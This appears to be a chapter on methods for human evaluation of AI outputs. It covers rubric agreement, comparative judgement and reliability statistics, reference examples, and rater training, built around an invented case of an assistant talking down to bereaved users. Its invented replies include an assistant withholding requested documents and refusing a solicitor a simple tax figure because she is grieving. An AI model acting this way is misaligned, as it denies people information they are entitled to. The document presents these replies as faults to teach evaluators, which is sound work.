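People can agree closely when each rubric item covers one definite thing. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked AI models' answers to Brazilian university entrance questions against yes-or-no rubric items, and they agreed on 94.5 per cent of 200 judgements (κ = .82). Exam answers suit a rubric, but *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a similar result for undesirable behaviour in AI models. Pairs of annotators decided whether a reply contained one particular violation that the project had assigned to it, and they agreed on 88.9 per cent of 90 replies (κ = .76). Naming a single fault seems to help, but not with a fault that is missing from the form, as OpenAI found with sycophancy.

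A criterion that sounds concrete can still be hard to apply. In *Autorubric* (2026), a second round of annotation covered 50 test items, and its agreement with the original labels ranged from a κ of .87 for naturalness to .51 for response length. Anyone can count words, but this rubric asked whether the length was "just right" or "too brief", which is as much a matter of judgement as naturalness. (The original labels date from when the items were written, so these figures partly measure how well a second reader could recover the writer's intention.)

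Agreement can look better once a team adds up the scores on separate criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of students' answers to critical online reasoning tasks, found that human raters often agreed more on the total score than on individual criteria. It concludes that the raters agree more on a holistic assessment. A simpler explanation is that errors on separate criteria partly cancel out in a sum, just as errors by separate evaluators do in an average. The result doesn't show that the raters would have agreed equally well if asked for a single overall score.

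Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared the two formats on the same AI outputs. They used an existing dataset in which three experts judged how well five language models followed each of 50 instructions. The experts gave every output an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about its separate requirements. The researchers then had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 judge the outputs both ways and measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares how two sets of scores order each pair of items. It is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

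The models' overall scores agreed with the experts better than their answers to the yes-or-no questions did. GPT-4o's τ with the experts was .54 for overall scores and .17 for the yes-or-no questions when it answered them all at once. Llama's figures were .47 and .17. One reason was that the models leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered the questions together. Their answers were closer to the experts' when they got each question separately. Huynh and colleagues also suspect that the formula lowered agreement, because it uses the share of "yes" answers and so gives every requirement the same weight.

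Their results for student essays were mixed. On one writing task, whose holistic rubric was very complicated, GPT-4o agreed with people more on nearly all the criteria than on the overall score. On the other two tasks, agreement was higher on the overall score than on most of the criteria. So splitting a judgement into parts seems to help when the overall question is confusing, and to hurt when the parts don't add up to the whole. This evidence applies only indirectly to a team of human evaluators, because it concerns agreement between people and two models that are now old.

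A rubric can also help evaluators choose between two answers. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts compared AI systems' answers to scholarly questions and agreed on the better one 84 per cent of the time. The best model judge fell 12.7 percentage points short of that rate without a rubric and 9.6 points short with one. The rubric seems to have helped by listing what a good answer should cover, and it might help people in the same way without determining their choice.

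### From choices to a scale

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats a common claim that evaluators agree more when choosing between two outputs than when giving absolute scores, because choosing is mentally simpler. It cites earlier work for this claim but does not test it. The claim is plausible. However, a single choice gives little information, so pairwise comparison needs a way to turn many choices into scores.

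In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone explained how comparing pairs can show how far apart items are in quality. People's impressions of an item vary a little from one occasion to the next, so the better of two items wins nearly every comparison if they are far apart, but only slightly more than half if they are close. The proportion of wins therefore indicates the distance between them. The method needs this inconsistency, because judges who never contradicted themselves or one another would produce an order but no distances.

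*Comparative judgement* now usually relies on the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives the probability that item *i* beats item *j*:

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(θᵢ − θⱼ) / (1 + e^(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Here θ is an item's position on the scale, in units called logits. In the invented case, a reply "wins" when an evaluator picks it as the more condescending. Two replies with the same θ each win half the time. A reply one logit higher than the other wins 73 per cent of the time, since e / (1 + e) = .73. A gap of two logits gives 88 per cent, and three gives 95. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) explain in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* that this model is mathematically equivalent to the Rasch model for tests, with a second item in place of the person who answers.

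A computer program estimates the scores from the choices by adjusting every θ until the formula predicts the number of wins each reply actually had. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some replies face harder opponents. For example, a reply that wins seven out of ten comparisons against replies that all have a θ of 0 has a θ of log(7/3), or about 0.85. If those opponents all had a θ of 1 instead, its θ would be about 1.85.

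Two replies can get comparable scores without being compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. Evaluators therefore don't need to judge all 1,770 possible pairs of 60 replies. If each reply appears in ten comparisons, they need only 300 judgements (60 × 10 / 2, because every judgement involves two replies), or 50 each for six evaluators.

The program also estimates a standard error for every score. From these, analysts calculate the *scale separation reliability*, or SSR, which is the share of the variance in the scores that is not due to error:

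SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 2.5 and the average squared standard error is 0.5, SSR is (2.5 − 0.5) / 2.5 = .80. SSR describes the whole group's final scores, so the closest earlier measure is the intraclass correlation for an average of several evaluators.

### A trial of benchmark scores against pairs

Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) tested benchmark scales and pairs on the same material in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*. Both formats rest on an idea they take from Laming, that every judgement is a comparison. An evaluator who scores replies one at a time compares each with her own standard or with whatever she has just read. A benchmark scale or a pair gives her something definite to compare it with.

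Bouwer and colleagues used 183 short texts in which Belgian fifth and sixth graders described to an alien what a school is. They had the texts typed and corrected the spelling so that handwriting and spelling errors could not influence the judges. Fourteen undergraduates with no experience of either method judged the texts. Two scored every text against five examples, which had assigned scores of 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points and came with notes on their strengths and weaknesses. Six others compared texts in pairs after half an hour of training, and the remaining six did so with only written instructions. All fourteen received the same list of criteria and were asked to judge each text as a whole.

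| | Two benchmark raters | Six trained comparative judges | Six untrained comparative judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements in total | 366 | 1,353 | 1,353 |
| Reliability of the final scores | .91 | .82 | .79 |
| Correlation with the benchmark scores | | .87 | .81 |

The correlations are high enough to suggest that both methods measured much the same quality. The benchmark scores were also more reliable and took far less time to produce. Each person judged for about four hours, so the benchmark raters spent roughly 8 hours in total and each group of comparative judges spent roughly 24. Bouwer and colleagues cite other research in which judging a text in a pair took less than a fifth as long as judging it on its own, but comparative judgement still took much longer in total than ordinary scoring.

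The .91, however, comes from only two raters, and another two might have agreed much less. Bouwer and colleagues also standardised each rater's scores before calculating it, which removed any difference in severity. So the figure shows that the two raters ordered and spaced the texts alike, but not that the examples made them equally strict. With six judges in each group, the difference between .82 and .79 is too small to show that half an hour of training improved the choices. The trained group needed nine comparisons per text to reach a reliability of .70, and the untrained group needed ten.

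The benchmark scores had a different weakness. They crowded towards the middle. A handful of texts got very low scores, but the rest lay closer together than in the comparative results, which followed a normal distribution. No text scored above the best example's 130 points, although the raters were free to go higher. On the comparative scale, about 7 per cent of the texts scored above that example. With a benchmark scale, the manager may therefore find it harder to tell which of the worst replies are very condescending and which are merely bad.

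The five examples also took part in the paired comparisons, which offers a check on the scale itself. Bouwer and colleagues converted the comparative scores to the same units, and the examples came out in the right order, at 74, 94, 98, 111 and 121. But the second and third, which the benchmark scale had placed 15 points apart, were only 4 points apart. Evenly spaced numbers on a form don't guarantee evenly spaced examples. (How a team finds examples that represent their points well is a task of its own.)

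### How many comparisons are enough

Advice on how many comparisons to collect has changed several times, and it is easy to misread because researchers count comparisons in two ways. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) recommends "ten comparisons for every representation" (item), meaning that a team should collect ten times as many judgements as it has items. Each judgement involves two items, so each item appears in 20 comparisons. For the 60 replies, this comes to 600 judgements, twice as many as in the calculation above. The table gives the main recommendations using the same way of counting.

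| Recommendation | Appearances per item | Judgements for 60 replies | Judgements per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues (2019), for a reliability of .70 | 10 to 14 | 300 to 420 | 50 to 70 |
| Verhavert and colleagues (2019), for a reliability of .90 | 26 to 37 | 780 to 1,110 | 130 to 185 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues (2022), for an accurate SSR | 41 | 1,230 | 205 |
| Kinnear and colleagues (2025), for an SSR of .80 | 20 | 600 | 100 |

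Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 assessments, all from education. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed the original choices from 101 datasets, a quarter of them from outside education. Both studies found that the number of appearances per item predicted reliability better than the number of judges did, but it explained only 28 per cent of the variation in SSR between the datasets Kinnear and colleagues used for this analysis. More comparisons can't make judges agree. When members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas, SSR stayed below .80 despite more than 100 appearances per product, probably because people like different things.

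Kinnear and colleagues also raised the usual threshold for an acceptable SSR from .70 to .80, after comparing SSR with a more direct measure, *split-half reliability*. To calculate it, an analyst randomly divides the judges into two groups, calculates separate scores from each group's choices and correlates the two sets. Across the 101 datasets, the median SSR was .91 and the median split-half reliability was .79. Some gap is natural because each group provides only half the data. For a fairer comparison, Kinnear and colleagues also calculated SSR from one group's choices alone. When that SSR was above .80, the two groups' scores correlated above .70 in 32 of 35 datasets.

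The figure of 41 appearances comes from a study in which Crompvoets and colleagues simulated choices between items whose true positions they knew, to find how many comparisons were needed before SSR could be trusted as an estimate of reliability. In their most demanding case, with 20 items that differed little, 41 appearances were enough for SSR to fall no more than .10 below the true reliability in 95 per cent of simulations. A margin of .05 took 72 appearances. They point out that fewer comparisons may still produce good scores, but that a team can't use SSR to check whether they have.

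Twenty appearances per reply seems a sensible plan for the manager. At the Belgian study's pace of a little over a minute per pair, each evaluator would need somewhat under two hours to make 100 judgements. The evaluators could score all 60 replies against a benchmark scale in less time, but only if the company already had a scale.

### When the reliability figure is too high

Some comparative judgement software uses *adaptive* pairing, which chooses each new pair based on the results so far rather than at random, and tends to match items that seem close in quality. This is meant to save effort, since comparing an excellent text with a dreadful one adds little information. Early studies reported very high reliability for this method, often higher than for conventional marking. Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate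 the reliability figure.

For example, suppose all 60 replies are equally condescending and every choice is a coin toss. Thirty replies win in the first round. After this and every later round, the program pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. By the end of the fifth round, one or two replies have won every time, against opponents that had also been winning, so the Bradley-Terry-Luce model gives them very high scores. With random pairs, these replies would next meet average scorers and probably lose some of the comparisons. With adaptive pairing, they seldom meet a low scorer, so few results lower the scores they got by luck. The scores spread out, and SSR rises because a wide spread counts as a sign of real differences.

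The datasets that Kinnear and colleagues collected fit this account. Among those with up to about 50 appearances per item, SSR averaged .92 with adaptive pairing and .85 without it. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), Digital Assess responded to the problem by making its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that the developers of one adaptive system worked out a remedy in response to Bramley's criticism. A team with 60 replies can avoid the problem by drawing random pairs before anyone starts judging. Adaptive pairing would save the team little work, and they could no longer take SSR at face value.

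Crompvoets and colleagues say that even with random pairing, SSR may overestimate reliability when judges apply different standards or the items differ very little. Both could happen here. The model gives each reply one position, as if all six evaluators were looking for the same thing, so five who agree could produce a respectable SSR even if the sixth consistently chooses differently on one kind of reply. Kinnear and colleagues mention several such gaps, the most extreme being an SSR of .76 and a split-half reliability of .26 with nine novice judges. They advise teams that use the method on unfamiliar material to report both figures. The manager can also check for misfit, as she could with the many-facet Rasch model. If nearly all the improbable choices come from the seventy-four-year-old and involve the younger helper, the group has two standards whatever the SSR is.

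### What a ranking leaves out

The scores from a set of comparisons average about zero, whether the replies are mostly kind or mostly insulting. A reply with a θ of −2 is one of the least condescending in its set, but it may still be unacceptable. The manager also can't judge the old version's replies in one session and the new version's in another, because both sets would average about zero even if the new version was far better. She has to mix the 30 replies from each version into a single set and compare the two versions' average scores. If she also includes a few replies that the company has already ruled just acceptable or just unacceptable, she can see how many of the others are more condescending than those.

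Sometimes she won't need this much detail. Jones and Davies (2023) note in *Comparative judgement in education research* that a yes-or-no verdict, or a scale with three or four levels, is enough for some purposes, and that comparative judgement is best where high precision matters. A rule for whether a particular reply may go to a widow needs only a yes or a no.

Paired choices also don't show what evaluators paid attention to. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* reviews studies of this question. In one, judges of student writing made notes to explain their choices, and 93.5 per cent of the comments concerned relevant qualities, mostly argument and organisation. In another, judges thought aloud, and handwriting or missing answers sometimes influenced them. Judges of AI outputs might similarly favour the longer reply. Paired choices are also open to the halo effect, in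 which a judgement about one feature influences the judgements about all the others. Some researchers say that pairs prevent it, but they only remove the separate scores that it would distort. An evaluator who dislikes a pet name may still overlook that the rest of the reply is excellent, and her choice won't show that this happened. The manager can ask for a one-sentence reason on every tenth pair, which would take little extra time and reveal the most obvious bad habits.

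Comparing replies to different people is harder than comparing two texts on one subject, because the evaluator must also read both users' messages and decide which reply talks down more to its own user. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* offers some encouragement. It tested comparative judgement on essays of about 570 to 610 words by learners of English whose ability varied less than in earlier studies, and concludes that the method remained reliable, even with essays on five different topics. But applied linguists did most of the judging, and the judges did not have to ask whether a text suited a particular reader.

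Scores from paired choices aren't automatically a correct standard for testing other methods, either. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compared Bradley-Terry-Luce scores, derived from people's paired choices, with scores that a language model assigned directly. Where the two methods ranked a pair of texts differently, four new annotators judged the pair without knowing which method had favoured which text. They mostly agreed with the model's scores. This shows that a Bradley-Terry-Luce score can misplace particular texts, but not that direct scoring is better in general, because the annotators judged only the disputed pairs. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, complain that comparative judgement has spread to high-stakes tests despite relatively little research on its use.

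The two comparative formats can make up for each other's weaknesses. Bouwer and colleagues describe having judges first compare a set of texts in pairs, which produces a scale that supplies the examples for a benchmark scale. Individual raters then score all later texts against those examples. In the invented case, the six evaluators would each spend two hours comparing pairs, but only once. After that, a single evaluator could score a new reply in about a minute. The paired choices would also show whether the examples are evenly spaced, which the Belgian scale's were not.

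## Building a set of reference examples

In the invented case, six evaluators have now ranked 60 replies to bereaved users by comparing them in pairs. A new evaluator who reads a sixty-first reply can't make much use of the ranking until someone picks a few of the ranked replies for her to compare it with. These replies are reference examples, which have an agreed verdict and show evaluators what that verdict means. Evaluators have to learn from them a standard that nobody has managed to define, so the manager needs to choose them carefully.

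### How people learn from examples

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that physicists learn much of their subject from examples. In a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he observed that every physics student knows force equals mass times acceleration, but has to rewrite the formula for a falling stone, a pendulum and every other kind of problem. No further rule covers the rewriting. Students work through problems until they can see how a new one resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn called these solved problems exemplars.

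A definition of condescension takes as much judgment to apply as the word itself. An example helps because it includes features that nobody thought to list, in the combination that led to the verdict, so an evaluator can compare a new reply with it in any respect. But the example will mislead her if she focuses on the wrong feature.

An example of condescension has no authority beyond the agreement of the people who chose it, because no experiment can check it the way physics students can check their answers. The manager therefore needs to know how meaningful that agreement is.

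### Agreeing on cases but not on principles

Casuistry is the practice of settling moral questions by examining the circumstances of particular cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, trace it to theologians and lawyers of the fourteenth to seventeenth centuries. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), drawing partly on their work in the 1970s with the American commission that drew up rules for research on human subjects. The eleven commissioners came from different professions and faiths, but they largely agreed on what researchers could do to children or prisoners, even though they disagreed about why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were surer of their judgements about kinds of cases than of any principle behind them.

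This is two participants' recollection of a single commission. The commission also agreed on three broad principles, which it published in the Belmont Report, so its members could agree on some abstractions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, found the same pattern in law. People in a legal dispute try to agree on the result and a fairly narrow reason for it, without needing to agree on a fundamental principle. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, added that people who disagree deeply can also agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech". Similarly, all six evaluators would accept a checklist item such as "respect the user's intelligence" but disagree about which replies meet it.

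Agreement on cases has a similar weakness, because people can reach the same verdict for different reasons and then disagree about a later case. Suppose evaluators A and B both condemn the treasure hunt reply, which named only one of the four documents a man had asked about. A objects that he didn't get what he asked for, while B objects that the assistant decided he couldn't cope with a list. If another reply gives a user all four documents but tells him to deal with one a day and not to look ahead, A passes it and B doesn't.

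No finite set of examples can rule this out, but the dispute is now about a particular reply, which the panel can judge and add to the set. If the manager had written down both reasons for the first verdict, she could have predicted the dispute and looked for a reply that would test it. She would have needed to do this even with written principles, since A and B could both have accepted the principle about respecting the user's intelligence. The objection still has some force, because evaluators who work alone may give opposite verdicts on such replies for weeks before anyone compares them.

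### Selecting and annotating the replies

The manager should take her examples from real outputs, because replies written as examples are likely to be cruder than anything the assistant produces. The sample needs to cover each version of the assistant, the usual kinds of request, and the full range from considerate to insulting. Her 60 ranked replies will do if she chose them this way.

The ranking doesn't show where condescension begins, so each evaluator also labels every reply on its own as not condescending, slightly condescending or very condescending. The manager then compares the labels with the ranking. Everyone labels the replies at the low end "not condescending". Higher up, some evaluators begin to choose "slightly condescending", and the boundary is where evaluators are evenly split between the two labels.

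For each level, she keeps replies on which all six agree. Bouwer and colleagues chose benchmarks in much the same way in their study of three scoring formats. They first took texts at evenly spaced points on the scale, then kept the text at each point that was most typical and on which three jurors' scores differed least.

She also keeps replies near each boundary that split the panel, so that evaluators can judge whether a new reply is better or worse than one that six people could not quite place. But not every split reply belongs there. The "Well done, that was very brave of you" reply seemed warm to some evaluators and insulting to others. It would land near the middle of a ranking because it wins about half its comparisons, but it would be useless as a middle example. She can tell such replies from true boundary cases by checking the ranges of acceptable scores that evaluators gave earlier,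 which cluster around the boundary for a true boundary case.

The question about a younger helper, which only the seventy-four-year-old evaluator finds condescending, should also stay out of the set until the company has asked more people her age. The set should include a note that the matter is undecided. Otherwise new evaluators may assume the company has approved such questions.

Each example needs a reason of one or two sentences that is specific to that reply and that user, such as "He asked for four documents and got one", rather than a general rule such as "Always give all the information". It helps to write the reasons after the ranking, because they can then describe what the evaluators responded to rather than what the manager expected them to notice.

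The manager must keep some replies with agreed verdicts out of the set so that she can use them as a test. Scorers for the US national school assessment get separate anchor papers, practice sets and qualifying sets in their training packets, according to *Training Packets*, a guide from the government's education statistics agency, NCES. The manager's six evaluators have already seen all 60 replies, so the ones she holds back can test only newcomers. To test the six, she needs new replies that other people have judged.

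### Ranking first, then scoring

The two-stage method uses a ranking from paired choices to supply the examples for a benchmark scale. *A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2020) reports a trial on stories by 160 Australian children aged 5 to 12. In the first stage, 23 experienced teachers made 3,532 comparisons, so each story appeared about 44 times. The ranking was very consistent, at .96 on a measure similar to scale separation reliability. Humphry and Heldsinger then kept 17 stories that were evenly spaced along the scale and typical of their level. They also analysed all 160 stories to describe how writing changes along the scale.

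In the second stage, 49 people who had not taken part in the first scored 25 of the remaining stories by deciding which example each story matched, or which two it fell between. They got a guide to the examples and very little training.

| | 12 invited teachers | 37 volunteers seeking certification |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two assessors | .84 | .86 |
| Lowest correlation between two assessors | .61 | .60 |
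| Average correlation with the mean of the others' scores | .90 | .93 |
| Standard deviation of assessors' severity, in points | 16 | 14 |

In an earlier study with simpler texts by younger children, each judge's average correlation with the others had ranged from .897 to .984. Scoring a story of up to four pages took about 7.4 minutes, which Humphry and Heldsinger consider comparable to scoring times in large testing programmes.

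Some of this agreement comes from how widely the stories vary, because correlations rise when items differ as much as a five-year-old's story and a twelve-year-old's. Sixty replies from two versions of one assistant would probably differ less. The correlations also don't measure severity, and the harshest assessors averaged about 30 points below their colleagues. The reference examples were 20 points apart on the scale, so one of these assessors would score a story about one and a half of these steps lower than a colleague would.

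Humphry and Heldsinger had no group that scored the stories without examples. Bouwer and colleagues did, although they chose their benchmarks using a jury's scores rather than paired choices. Among untrained students who gave free holistic scores, differences between raters accounted for 35 per cent of the variance. With benchmarks, this fell to 8 per cent, the same as with a checklist. But the reliability of a single rater, calculated without regard to severity, was higher with benchmarks on one writing task (.64 against .48) and lower on the other (.48 against .60), and neither difference was statistically significant. The examples seem to have made raters about equally strict without making them rank the texts more similarly. Examples alone may therefore not resolve disagreements about which outputs are better.

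The choice of examples can also change how raters rank the work they score. In *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment*, Osborn Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2009) had raters score the same writing samples under a common rubric with two different sets of examples, one from the pupils' own school grade and the other from three grades. The two sets led to different scores and a different ranking. The researchers had to presume that the examples caused this, rather than one group of raters being stricter. The change in ranking matters more than the change in scores, because it means the examples influenced what raters considered good writing.

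Evaluators can't compare scores based on different sets of reference examples as if they were on the same scale. If the manager draws her examples only from the old version of the assistant and a colleague draws from both versions, they may even disagree about which version is better.

### Nine examples for the bereavement case

The examples and numbers below are invented. The set has two clear cases for each level, two boundary cases between "not" and "slightly", and one between "slightly" and "very". The lower boundary has the extra example because it separates the replies the company releases from those it rejects. Position is a reply's score in logits, calculated from the paired choices, and a higher score means a more condescending reply.

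| | Position | User's message and assistant's reply | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | A woman says she can hold only one thing in her head this week and asks for the bank's documents one at a time. The reply names the death certificate and says the next can wait. | Not: 6 | She asked for this pace. |
| 2 | −1.7 | A retired nurse asks for a telling-off. The reply calls her "love" and orders her to eat an egg and go to bed. | Not: 6 | It speaks to her as she asked. |
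| 3 | −0.8 | A woman asks how to cancel her late mother's phone contract. The reply gives every step and ends, "Be gentle with yourself today." | Not: 4; slightly: 2 | She didn't ask for the advice, but it is brief and follows a full answer. |
| 4 | −0.6 | A man mentions his father's will and asks about probate. The reply answers fully but spends a line on what a will is. | Not: 3; slightly: 3 | He plainly knows, but the line is easy to skip. |
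| 5 | 0.1 | A man asks for a death notice. The reply drafts a good one and tells him to have it checked, "as grief makes it easy to slip up". | Slightly: 6 | It doubts his competence without cause, but he gets his notice. |
| 6 | 0.9 | A woman asks which of two pension forms to send. The reply names the right one and explains that she must sign it, fold it and add a stamp. | Slightly: 6 | It answers her, then instructs her as if she had never posted a letter. |
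| 7 | 1.5 | A widow asks for the bank's telephone number. The reply begins, "Now, Margaret, go and find a pen," and gives the number and opening hours. | Slightly: 3; very: 3 | It orders her about but withholds nothing. |
| 8 | 2.1 | A man asks which documents the bank will want. The reply says there are four, names one and tells him to come back when he has found it. | Very: 6 | It decides for him that he can't cope with a list. |
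| 9 | 2.8 | A solicitor asks for the inheritance tax threshold on her mother's estate. The reply politely suggests leaving figures until she feels calmer. | Very: 6 | It refuses a simple fact because she is bereaved. |

Examples 1 and 8 use almost the same words but are at opposite ends of the scale. Example 2 is harmless despite being full of orders and endearments. The worst of the nine, example 9, is courteous throughout. An evaluator who reads them together will find it hard to believe that tone, pace or pet names are enough to decide a rating.

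A team that can't assemble nine examples at once can begin with fewer. Bouwer and colleagues suggest starting with one example of average quality and adding others over time. Here, example 4 would be a sensible first choice because it marks the line that evaluators most need to find.

### Matching a new reply to past cases

A company that records its verdicts for a year will have thousands of examples, and evaluators will need help finding the relevant ones. Researchers at the University of Washington have borrowed a solution from common law, in which courts follow earlier decisions in cases with similar facts.

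Feng and colleagues proposed a process for building a "case repository" and illustrated it with requests for legal advice. They collected 33 questions, many from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer were appropriate, from a refusal to specific advice, and what this depended on. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, it depended partly on whether children played the games and on what data the advertisers collected. GPT-4 then wrote variations of each question that changed one of these factors. In one variation of the game company question, the advertisers collected no data, and in another they shared what they collected with the company. In the proposed final step, members of the public would rate possible answers for appropriateness and harm, and correct variations that made no sense.

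The manager could use such variations to test a boundary, keeping a reply fixed and changing only whether the user had asked for a slower pace, as examples 1 and 8 nearly do. Feng and colleagues warn that a case makes a weak precedent if it lacks key details or if people don't much care about the outcome.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with the team, covers the project in a wider discussion of law and AI. It traces the approach mainly to Sunstein's idea that people can agree on particular cases even when they would struggle to agree on principles and how to apply them. The article presents cases as a better foundation than a company's written principles, whereas Feng and colleagues describe cases as a complement to those principles.

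Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested how well people decide new cases from old ones. Their method has three steps:

1. Software converts every case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then retrieves the past cases nearest to the new one.
2. The evaluator marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable. A precedent is similar enough in the ways that matter to support the same decision.
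3. The verdicts on the chosen precedents determine the new verdict.

In the test, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two demographic groups rated the toxicity of social media posts. Chen and Zhang compared this method with consulting the written guidelines for the task. In four of the five groups, people made significantly more accurate decisions with the precedents, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. The gains were larger when a language model did the task. Retrieving more cases helped in most groups.

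The participants also made their own decision after reviewing the precedents. In those four groups, the improvement was significant only when the precedents were binding, meaning that the verdict followed automatically from the cases the participant had marked, and not when participants decided for themselves. This suggests that the manager should ask evaluators which example a reply most resembles and give the reply that example's level, instead of giving evaluators the table and asking for a score.

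When precedents are binding, evaluators repeat any mistakes in the earlier verdicts. The trial compared the use of cases to the use of guidelines, so it doesn't show how well people would do with both.

Retrieval would be harder for condescension, because Examples 1 and 8 are so alike in wording that software searching for one would probably return the other. The evaluator would then have to notice that it doesn't apply. The method still depends on her judgement, but it makes that judgement easier to inspect. Chen and Zhang point out that when two people disagree, one can look at which precedents each chose. This also partly answers the old complaint about casuistry, that a clever person can find a case to support any conclusion.

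### Misleading, missing and outdated examples

Suppose all the condescending examples contained a first name or a pet name. A new evaluator could classify them all correctly just by looking for names, and the manager would think the evaluator had learned the standard. The evaluator would then judge the treasure hunt acceptable and the reply to the nurse condescending. The manager can't correct a reply's tone the way Bouwer and colleagues corrected spelling in their Belgian trial, but she can make sure that each striking feature appears in both good and bad examples.

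She can also test for the problem by altering a held-back reply. Bramley (2009) used this technique on exam papers in *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality*. If she removes the pet name from the reply to the nurse and the verdict doesn't change, the evaluator has probably understood the example. If the evaluator accepts an insulting reply once its pet name is gone, the evaluator has learned to object to pet names rather than insults.

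Sets often lack middle cases because the extremes are easiest to choose and to agree on. An evaluator who has seen only examples 1, 2, 8 and 9 knows little more than that most live replies fall somewhere between them. Differences in severity matter most for borderline replies, so she most needs comparisons for those.

A middle example can also be in the wrong place. In the Belgian trial, two experts had agreed on the second-lowest benchmark, which was supposed to represent low quality. It was at the 14th percentile by benchmark scores but at the 33rd by paired ranking, close to the average example. Texts of distinctly low quality therefore had no close match.

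Examples also go out of date. An old version of the assistant may have condescended through pet names and exclamation marks, while a later version may do so through measured paragraphs that explain the obvious. The verdicts on the old replies would still be correct, but those replies would be little help in judging the new ones. Bouwer and colleagues saw a related effect when raters applied one of their benchmark scales to a different genre of writing. The reliability of the five raters' average fell from .92 to .84. On their other scale, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant.

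When a new version of the assistant comes out, the manager can have evaluators compare some of its replies with the nine examples in pairs. This places the new replies on the existing scale, so she can replace a dated example with a current one at the same position. She should record why each example left the set. An example retired for its style is still a sound precedent, but if the panel changed its mind about an example, every verdict that relied on it should be reviewed.

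## Training evaluators to a common standard

Reference examples show a new evaluator what the company's verdicts mean, but she may still judge more strictly or leniently than her colleagues, as some of Humphry and Heldsinger's assessors did. Suppose the invented company hires twelve more evaluators. They have to learn to judge unlabelled replies as the original six would.

### A frame-of-reference session

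Employers have the same problem when several managers rate staff or job candidates. An older form of training warned raters about common errors, such as leniency, but its results were inconsistent. In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed *frame-of-reference training* as an alternative, which tries to give raters a shared idea of what good and poor performance look like. A typical session lasts about 45 minutes and has five steps:

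1. The trainer hands out the rating scales and reads the definition of each quality and the description of each level aloud.
2. The trainer describes behaviour that illustrates each level.
3. Everyone watches a practice performance that is good in some respects and poor in others, and rates it alone.
4. The trainer writes all the ratings on a whiteboard, and the group discusses them.
5. The trainer gives the *target score* for each quality, which experts have agreed in advance, and explains the reasons for it.

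The manager can run this session with few changes. She trains six of the newcomers first and the other six later, so that she can compare the two groups. She takes only a few minutes to read out the question and the three levels, because no definition of condescension will decide many cases. She then goes through the nine reference examples, spending longest on examples 1 and 8, which a newcomer could easily confuse.

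For practice, the manager uses a reply she kept out of the set. A woman who has run a shop for thirty years asks how to close her late husband's business account. The assistant sets out every step correctly, then suggests that she ask somebody to sit with her while she fills in the form. Each newcomer writes down a verdict and a one-sentence reason before anyone speaks. The manager then displays the verdicts without names. Two are "not condescending", three are "slightly" and one is "very". The original six all said "slightly", and the manager explains that the suggestion is condescending because it implies that a shopkeeper might not manage a form, but only slightly so because it follows a full answer.

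A newcomer could easily conclude from this that the assistant should never suggest a companion. In the next practice example, therefore, a man says he has misread the same form three times since the funeral and asks what might help. The assistant suggests filling it in with a friend, and the target verdict is "not condescending". Anyone who marks this reply down has learned to penalize any suggestion of a companion, and the manager can correct the mistake while everyone still remembers the shopkeeper.

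### What the training changes

Researchers pooled four studies of this kind of session, run at three American universities between 2007 and 2012. They compared 302 undergraduates who had the training with 169 who heard the definitions and then watched a general film about assessing performance. All the students then rated two videos of about 15 minutes each. In each video, a different executive played a sales manager meeting a subordinate. Experienced assessors had judged one executive below average on most qualities and the other above average.

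The researchers then worked out how much of the variation in the ratings came from each source.

| Source of variation | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between the good and the poor performance | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Students' different views of how far apart the two performances were | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Unexplained variation | 25.9% | 39.3% |

What was on the screen accounted for more than half of the variation in the trained students' ratings, but only a third in the untrained students' ratings. Most of the remaining variation among the untrained students depended on who was rating or had no identifiable cause. The university where the session took place made almost no difference in either group.

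The training mostly helped students rate the poor performance. Trained and untrained students gave the good one similar ratings, but untrained students were more generous to the poor one on five of the six ratings. The researchers suggest including more examples of poor performance in the training. The manager should do so, because a newcomer who is too generous will let condescending replies through.

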